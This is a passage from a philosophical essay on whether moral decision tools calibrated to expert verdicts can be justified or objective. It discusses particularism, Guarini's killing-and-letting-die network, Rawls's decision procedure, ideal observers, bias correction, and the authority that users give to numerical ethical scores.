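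The common element can be complicated. Suppose four games have no single feature in common, but the first and second share one feature, the second and third share another, and the third and fourth share a third. Every game then has at least one of the three features, and a learner could rely on that. Jackson, Pettit and Smith find it incredible that people would apply the word "right" so consistently if right actions were a random mess at the descriptive level. They add that people who argue about morality expect descriptive similarities to matter. For example, someone who objects to contraception as unnatural has to explain why wearing glasses, which is also unnatural, is not wrong.

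In *Can a Particularist Learn the Difference Between Right and Wrong?*, Dancy (1999) accepts the challenge and denies that learning from instances requires the kind of similarity that only a generalist can recognize. Tsu defends particularists with several more specific replies. Jay Garfield argues that people could learn a pattern only if it were short and clear, and that somebody should then have managed to state it. Eleanor Rosch found that people identify robins as birds faster than they identify penguins as birds, which suggests that they learn many concepts from typical examples. John Horty describes competence as knowing defaults, such as "birds fly", and knowing when they fail.

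Garfield's reply is the weakest of these, because people often follow rules they can't state. Native speakers can hear that a sentence is ungrammatical without knowing which rule it breaks. Rosch's and Horty's accounts may well refute the claim that all right actions have something in common, but a designer doesn't need a common feature. Similarity to typical examples and defaults with exceptions are both patterns that a program can use.

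McDowell gives a more serious reply, which locates the pattern in people instead of actions. A community groups very different actions together because its members share interests, feelings and a sense of what resembles what. Outsiders can't learn from descriptions alone which further actions belong in the group. He also argues that it would be no less remarkable for pupils to guess a hidden formula from a few examples than for them simply to go on correctly after seeing those examples.

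If McDowell is right, a designer should expect to need many verdicts from people who share the outlook, and a program that can learn some of their sense of which cases are alike. This makes a short formula less likely but doesn't rule out imitating their verdicts. Machine learning also makes it less mysterious how a formula could be found, because a program can reach one by gradually adjusting its weights to fit examples, without guessing the whole formula at once.

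Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge give a more ambitious version of the argument from learning. They think a wise person can judge well in a very wide range of new situations because that person has internalized "a finite and manageable set of non-hedged moral principles" that together codify all of morality (quoted in Leibowitz 2014, *Explaining Moral Knowledge*). Leibowitz thinks wisdom could instead be a wide-ranging skill that fails in completely unfamiliar circumstances. Both explanations fit what people can do in familiar cases, where most tools would operate.

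### A network trained on killing and letting die

Dancy suggested that artificial neural networks might show how someone could learn right from wrong without moral rules. Guarini tested this with a small network that classified actions as permissible or impermissible. Each case describes Jack or Jill killing the other or allowing the other to die, with one or more of six motives and eight consequences. The network received each case phrase by phrase. Guarini trained it on 59 cases and tested it on 267 others.

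The network received no moral rules, but what it learned looked more like Ross's view than Dancy's. When Guarini examined how it represented the cases internally, killing, revenge and the suffering of many innocents generally moved a case toward the impermissible side. Self-defense, relief from extreme suffering and freedom from an imposed burden moved it the other way. The network also classified "Jill kills Jack" as impermissible, with no motive or consequence given, although all its training cases were longer.

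The network classified killing someone to escape an imposed burden as impermissible, but by one statistical measure its internal representation of such a case was closer to the permissible cases. Guarini attributes this to a change in the relative strength of killing and freedom between the network's internal layer and its output, though both kept their directions throughout.

Guarini uses the results to argue against extreme holism, the view that features have no tendency to count one way or the other outside a particular case. If that were true, a learner would have to store every verdict separately and would have nothing to apply to a new case. Dancy is aware of this problem and allows features to have a default direction that context can reverse.

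The argument against extreme holism is sound for prediction, but the network is weak evidence about human morality. It could learn only the pattern in the verdicts it was trained on. If killing counts against an action in all of those verdicts, the network will probably learn that it does, whether or not it does in the cases that philosophers or hospital ethicists find difficult. A better test would be to train a network on experts' verdicts about cases in which particularists expect reversals, and check whether allowing reversals improves its predictions on held-out cases.

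### Which objection affects which tool

Dancy's reversals are a problem for tools that give each input a fixed direction, including the Metric of Evil, REV and GenEth. Designers can deal with known reversals by adding interactions or choosing better inputs, but unknown ones will cause errors.

If moral verdicts follow a pattern that is too complicated to survey, readable formulas and lists of rules will always leave some of it out, but a neural network or language model might still learn it from enough examples. Then the necessity reading of Reed and Jones's claim would be false, because a tool could match experts even though nobody could fully meet the condition.

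Strong shapelessness would be a more serious problem, because no program, however flexible, can learn a pattern that doesn't exist. It threatens tools that take only descriptive inputs, such as the counts the Metric uses. The problem only partly applies to REV and GenEth, because their inputs are already moral judgments rather than the measurable facts that Reed and Jones wanted.

The kidney surveys are some evidence against strong shapelessness, since models predicted most of people's held-out choices from a few descriptive features. But participants knew nothing else about the patients, so they had little else on which to base their choices. Delphi's success is also hard to interpret, because a description that contains a word like "genocide" already includes part of the moral judgment.

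Researchers could test the stronger thesis more directly by having experts judge complete hospital files and training a flexible model on two versions of each file, one with morally loaded words and one without. If the model matched experts on new files only when the loaded words were present, and more training examples didn't help, particularists would have much better evidence than they have now. If it did equally well without those words, the experts' verdicts would follow a descriptive pattern, even if no one could write it down.

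## Whether agreement with experts makes a verdict objective

Even if researchers find the factors behind expert verdicts and build a tool from them that matches experts on new cases, a patient or a commander could still ask why the experts' opinion should settle anything. The political philosopher John Rawls (1951), in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, gave conditions under which principles that reproduce people's verdicts would also justify those verdicts. His procedure resembles calibration, but it sets much stricter requirements for the judges, the verdicts and the principles.

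### Rawls's procedure

A competent moral judge, in Rawls's sense, has at least normal intelligence and knows both ordinary facts about the world and the particular facts of the case. Such a judge looks for reasons on each side, is willing to reconsider, tries to allow for personal prejudices, and imagines every interest at stake as carefully as if it were the judge's own. Rawls rules out defining competence by a judge's verdicts or principles, because he wants to use competent judges' verdicts as evidence for principles, and choosing the judges for their principles would make that circular.

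Only some of a competent judge's verdicts count as evidence. Rawls calls them considered judgments and sets seven conditions:

- The judge will not suffer for giving the verdict.
- The judge does not stand to gain from it.
- The case is a real conflict of interests, preferably an ordinary one that isn't especially difficult.
- The judge has looked carefully into the facts, and everyone concerned has had a chance to speak.
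- The judge feels certain.
- Competent judges at other times and places have given the same verdict on similar cases.
- The judge did not reach the verdict by systematically applying ethical principles.

The next step is to look for an explication, a set of principles that any competent person could apply to the same cases to reach the judges' verdicts. The principles should be few and easy to state in ordinary language. They must be principles that could have produced the judgments, but Rawls stresses that an explication is "not a theory about the actual causes" of them. A designer could therefore meet Rawls's standard without meeting Reed and Jones's condition.

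A readable formula that matched every considered judgment would be close to an explication, unlike a large neural network, which no user could apply. But for Rawls, a match is only one of four reasons to accept a set of principles. Competent judges must also come to accept the principles after open discussion, and the principles must settle, in a way that nearly all competent judges find acceptable, cases that have divided people. Finally, when a principle conflicts with a verdict, the judges must sometimes conclude that the verdict was mistaken. For example, people often condemn someone for a trait that person could not have changed, but many withdraw the condemnation when they notice that it conflicts with a principle they accept.

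Calibration has no equivalent of this last test, because it counts every mismatch as the tool's error. If a committee saw a formula's output and admitted its own verdict was wrong, Rawls would count that in the formula's favor, but the mismatch would still lower the agreement rate. GenEth comes closest to his test, because an ethicist who discovers a contradiction may withdraw a verdict.

### Objections to the procedure

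Most of the verdicts designers have used would fail Rawls's conditions. REV's dilemmas were hypothetical, deliberately difficult and divisive. Some of the Metric's Army experts were judging their own country. METHAD learned partly from casebook solutions, whose authors may well have reasoned from Beauchamp and Childress's principles, so its success can't be evidence for those principles.

In *Rawls's Justification Model for Ethics*, Alican (2017) objects to Rawls's requirement that competent judges at other times and places agree. If Rawls applies it strictly, his procedure may justify only what nearly everyone already accepts. If he relaxes it, he favors some competent judges over others for no reason that the procedure supplies. Alican points to ancient Athens, where people accepted class distinctions that Rawls's principles of justice reject, and to modern economists, who disagree about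 free markets and social welfare although neither side seems incompetent.

The economists are the better example. Rawls could reply that an Athenian who imagined the interests of the lower classes as his own would not have accepted those distinctions, so their defenders were not competent judges. But this reply depends on requiring competent judges to give every interest equal care, which means the definition of competence already contains some morality. Rawls says he chose the marks of competence because they help people come to know things, but an Athenian who thought some people's interests mattered less would deny that equal care does this.

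A strict requirement that experts agree can exclude most cases. The surveyed bioethics consultants broadly agreed about only one of seven patients in a vegetative state. Rawls expected ethics to advance piece by piece and thought that the only way to show that a successful explication exists is to produce one. His view is reasonable, but it would justify a tool's verdicts only where competent judges agree, which is also where the Andersons would let machines decide.

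Counting only judgments held with certainty can also distort the evidence. In *Reflective Equilibrium*, Knight imagines a person with far-right commitments who feels some pull toward equality but has little confidence in it. Discarding this person's hesitant judgments would remove the ones that might have led them to revise the others.

Rawls defends the objectivity of moral knowledge by analogy with science. He thinks moral knowledge is objective if people have a reasonable and reliable method for deciding between moral rules, regardless of what causes their judgments or how much moral codes vary. O'Neil, in *On Rawls' Justification Procedure*, defends him on this ground against the philosophers R. M. Hare and Peter Singer, who had accused him of subjectivism. A critic might object that a decision could pass every test and still be unjustified. Rawls answers that the critic may be expecting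 a logical proof, which scientists can't give for their standards of evidence either.

But a bad standard of evidence will sooner or later produce failed predictions, while Rawls's principles can be tested only against further opinions of competent judges. The philosopher Richard Brandt made a related objection to Rawls's later method, reflective equilibrium, in which people revise their principles and judgments until the two agree. Brandt saw no reason to think that initial confidence in a moral belief makes it credible. Knight replies that a person who has weighed the rival principles and arguments usually has a more credible view than one who hasn't. This is a fair defense of the method, but it doesn't support a tool calibrated to experts' first answers, which they give before any such weighing.

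### Ideal observers

Another way to give agreement more authority is to imagine better judges. In 1952 Roderick Firth proposed that to call an act wrong is to say that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way. According to Ben-Moshe's *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*, Firth's observer knows every non-ethical fact, and Firth thought any plausible description of it would be "a partial description of God." The encyclopedia article *Ideal Observer Theories of Ethics* explains that the observer's knowledge excludes moral facts because it would be uninformative to say that an act is right if someone who already knows every moral fact would approve of it.

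On Firth's theory, two people who disagree about an act are making claims about the same observer, so they contradict each other. They would not contradict each other if each were only saying whether their own society disapproves of the act. *Absolutist-Dispositional Meta-Ethics and Genuine Moral Disagreement* (2022) defends the theory for how it handles disagreement.

Nobody can collect verdicts from such an observer, however, and Ben-Moshe doubts that people could know its reactions or have reason to follow them. He prefers Adam Smith's impartial spectator, an ideal that people construct from ordinary life. They learn to see themselves through other people's eyes, discover that real onlookers are often misinformed or have a stake in the matter, and imagine one who is well informed and has no stake. This spectator can still share a society's prejudices. In a slaveholding society, it may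 consider the interests of "all concerned" but count only slaveholders. It escapes this prejudice when "all concerned" includes everyone the action affects. A panel of well-informed experts with nothing to gain may also leave out enslaved people.

Philosophers also disagree about whether an observer's approval makes an act right or is only evidence that it is right. If it is evidence, informed and impartial observers are preferable because they are less likely to be mistaken. If approval makes acts right, there is no prior truth to be mistaken about, and defenders of this view have to explain why an informed reaction counts and an ignorant one doesn't. *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, part of a debate that David Enoch started, criticizes theories that base moral facts on human responses but give some responses more authority than others. Ben-Moshe's account suggests one answer, that people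 already want to deserve approval as well as receive it. This wish explains why they try to correct their reactions, but someone without it would have no reason to accept the correction.

### What causes a verdict may not justify it

A thorough search for the factors that shape expert judgment will turn up influences that nobody would defend. For a hospital committee, the list might include the patient's consent and chance of survival, but also the patient's social status, the order of the files and how tired the members were. The experiments measure only how much each factor changes the verdict, so they can't show which factors are reasons and which are distortions.

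Removing a distortion can also lower the agreement rate, as it would with the wording of the disease example. Suppose a committee has made 100 choices between two patients who need the same kidney. In 80 of them, it chose the patient with the greater medical need. In the other 20, the needier patient was a foreigner, and the committee chose the compatriot 15 times. A tool that considers both need and nationality can match 95 choices, while one that considers only need matches 85. Most people would prefer the need-only tool, but they can't defend that preference by citing the agreement rate.

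Even with order effects, which look easier to remove because the facts of the case are the same in either order, two designers can agree that order is irrelevant and still get opposite verdicts. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's participants, on average, rated diverting the boxcar as good when they saw that case first and as slightly bad when they saw it later. A designer who averages the two ratings would call the action slightly good. Another might think that the earlier cases had reminded people what it means to sacrifice someone, and so keep only the later rating, which makes the action slightly bad.

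Knowing more about the causes doesn't settle such disputes. Knight describes a brain-imaging study by Greene and colleagues (2001), in which areas associated with emotion were more active when people considered pushing a person off a footbridge than when they considered the original trolley problem. Singer attributes the difference to evolution, since people could push someone to their death a million years ago but couldn't divert a trolley. He then says this difference doesn't matter morally, which is a moral judgment that no brain scan could supply. Someone who thinks it is worse to use a person's body as a tool could accept the same causal explanation and still hold that evolution gave people an emotion that responds to a real reason.

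Rawls still faces the problem when he sets causes aside, because he has to know something about them and judge which are distortions. He excludes verdicts that fear or self-interest might have influenced, and when a principle overturns a verdict, he hopes to find that a factual mistake or a bias caused it.

### Correcting experts by their own standards

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg think designers can make these corrections without imposing their own morality. Most people accept that moral judgments shouldn't rest on ignorance, inattention, confusion, excessive emotion or bias, and they criticize opponents for them. A program could therefore predict how people would judge without these faults. The idea comes from US Supreme Court Justice Thurgood Marshall, who argued in the 1970s that Americans knew too little about the death penalty and would find it shocking and unjust if they were better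 informed. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg cite Sarat and Vidmar (1976) as confirming this.

They suggest a separate experiment for each fault. To measure the effect of ignorance, researchers would give participants different amounts of information about the same case. To measure confusion, they would ask participants to choose between patients who differ in three, six or nine features, then compare the choices. To reduce bias, they would hide features such as race and religion. They would then check whether similar black and white patients still had different chances of getting a kidney, since a postal code can reveal race indirectly. If wording affects verdicts, the program would predict the verdict of someone who had seen both wordings.

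These experiments are better than leaving every distortion in place, but they aren't neutral. Correcting ignorance requires choosing which facts to present, since nobody can read everything. A participant who reads about wrongful convictions may come to oppose the death penalty, while one who reads about victims' families may come to support it, and both kinds of information are true and relevant. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg also admit that confusion is hard to distinguish from a legitimate response to context. If a patient's age matters to someone only when nine features are listed, that person may be overwhelmed or may have noticed how age combines with another feature.

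Bias raises the hardest problem. In Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg's surveys, the vast majority said that race, gender, religion and wealth should not affect who gets a kidney, so removing these features applies a standard that most participants share. But suppose an expert believes, after careful thought, that compatriots should come first. Nationality would stay in the tool under the expert's own standards, so a designer who removes it is applying someone else's. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg also count favoritism toward family and friends as a bias, although many people think parents ought to favor their own children in at least some decisions.

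A corrected tool is also harder to test, because it predicts verdicts that nobody has yet given. Researchers could inform a new group of experts and see whether their verdicts change as the tool predicted, but they can't do this with perfectly informed and unbiased experts. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg accept that perfection is out of reach, and they treat the ideal verdict as evidence of what is right, though the verdict might still be wrong.

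### The four meanings of "objective"

A tool's inputs can become less objective as the tool becomes fairer. For example, it might stop using a patient's nationality, which anyone can copy from a passport, and instead use whether the patient consented freely, which two doctors may disagree about.

Repeatable output is the easiest kind of objectivity to achieve and the least morally significant, because the tool that favors compatriots would favor them every time.

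Agreement with experts is more valuable if they reached their verdicts independently and are usually right. Suppose each of 35 experts has a 70 percent chance of giving the true verdict on a yes-or-no question. If their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 99 percent of the time. If each has only a 40 percent chance, the majority will be right about 11 percent of the time. Both panels could reach large majorities, so a designer can't tell from a high agreement rate which panel they have. If the experts share a bias, their errors are not independent, and the majority of 35 may be little more reliable than a single expert.

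Whether a moral verdict can be true regardless of what anyone thinks depends on what morality is, and the main positions on that question would value the tool differently. A realist can treat expert agreement as evidence of a truth independent of the experts' opinions, as some defenders of reflective equilibrium do. That evidence is only as strong as the reasons to think that experts detect moral facts, and a designer can show at most that the experts are informed, careful and impartial.

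Constructivists hold that a moral claim is correct if the right procedure would lead people to accept it, so they can call a verdict objective without supposing that moral facts exist apart from human reasoning. Knight quotes the later Rawls as claiming objectivity only for "limited political purposes". Constructivists would give a lot of weight to agreement among experts who followed the right procedure, but very little to agreement in a ten-minute survey.

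Relativists think moral claims are correct only relative to an outlook, so a tool that matches a group's settled views might be as correct for that group as any tool can be. Its verdicts would still need to be labeled as that group's. Reed and Jones cite an argument that autonomy means individual choice in Western medical ethics, while the family has a larger role in East Asian ethics. A tool calibrated in Boston could therefore be wrong for a hospital in Seoul even if everyone entered the same facts. Even in Boston, a relativist can reject a verdict that rests on a factual error or conflicts with the group's deeper commitments.

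Expressivists think that moral judgments express attitudes, such as disapproval, instead of reporting facts. On this view, the program predicts what experts would disapprove of, and its output becomes a moral judgment only when a user adopts the attitude. Expressivists can still prefer attitudes that are informed, consistent and impartial. They can also say that cruelty would be wrong even if everybody approved of it, because this expresses their own disapproval of cruelty in that situation. Expressivists, realists and constructivists all need more than a high agreement rate to infer that an act is wrong.

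### The authority of a number

Few users will consider these arguments before they act on a score. The historian Theodore Porter argued in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) that officials whose own judgment carries little authority turn to quantitative rules, which make their decisions look impersonal. An ethical score could do the same for a commander, who seems to be reporting a measurement when he or she says "the model rated this plan less evil", even though the designers chose the experts, the inputs and the form of the equation.

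Reed and Jones warn that many users ignore a program that gives no reasons, while credulous users believe whatever it displays and cannot spot exceptions. They also quote a 1987 warning that a person who only watches a needle and pushes a button when it moves from green to red has a merely symbolic part in the decision. They think designers should explain a tool's limits clearly, but they knew of no well-tested way to give users the right amount of confidence in it.

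Defenders of such tools can reply that the alternative is often worse. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg would give a surgeon who has to choose a patient at 3 a.m. a program trained on the surgeon's own earlier judgments. Suppose the tired surgeon departs from his rested verdict in 20 percent of cases, and the program independently departs from it in 15 percent. They will agree in 71 percent of cases, and their shared answer will match the rested verdict in 96 percent of those. When they disagree, the program will match the rested verdict only 59 percent of the time. The surgeon therefore has good reason to be confident when the program agrees with him, but if it disagrees, he has reason to think again or call a colleague rather than defer to it.

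This benefit requires no theory of moral truth. It is limited, though, because the program can correct for tiredness but not for a prejudice the surgeon has when rested. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg compare moral aids to satellite navigation, which drivers rightly trust over their own sense of direction. But drivers learned to trust it by finding out whether it got them to their destination.

An aid partly makes up for this missing feedback if people can inspect it. If the surgeon sees that the program preferred one patient because of a postal code, he can reject the output, and the hospital can change the formula. Reed and Jones similarly suggest that analysts use the Metric as a prompt to reconsider a plan or notice harms they had underrated. These checks don't help if a robot acts on the output at once. Reed and Jones point out that a robot doesn't need an explanation to comply, so the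 reliability of the verdict matters even more when nobody has time to question it.
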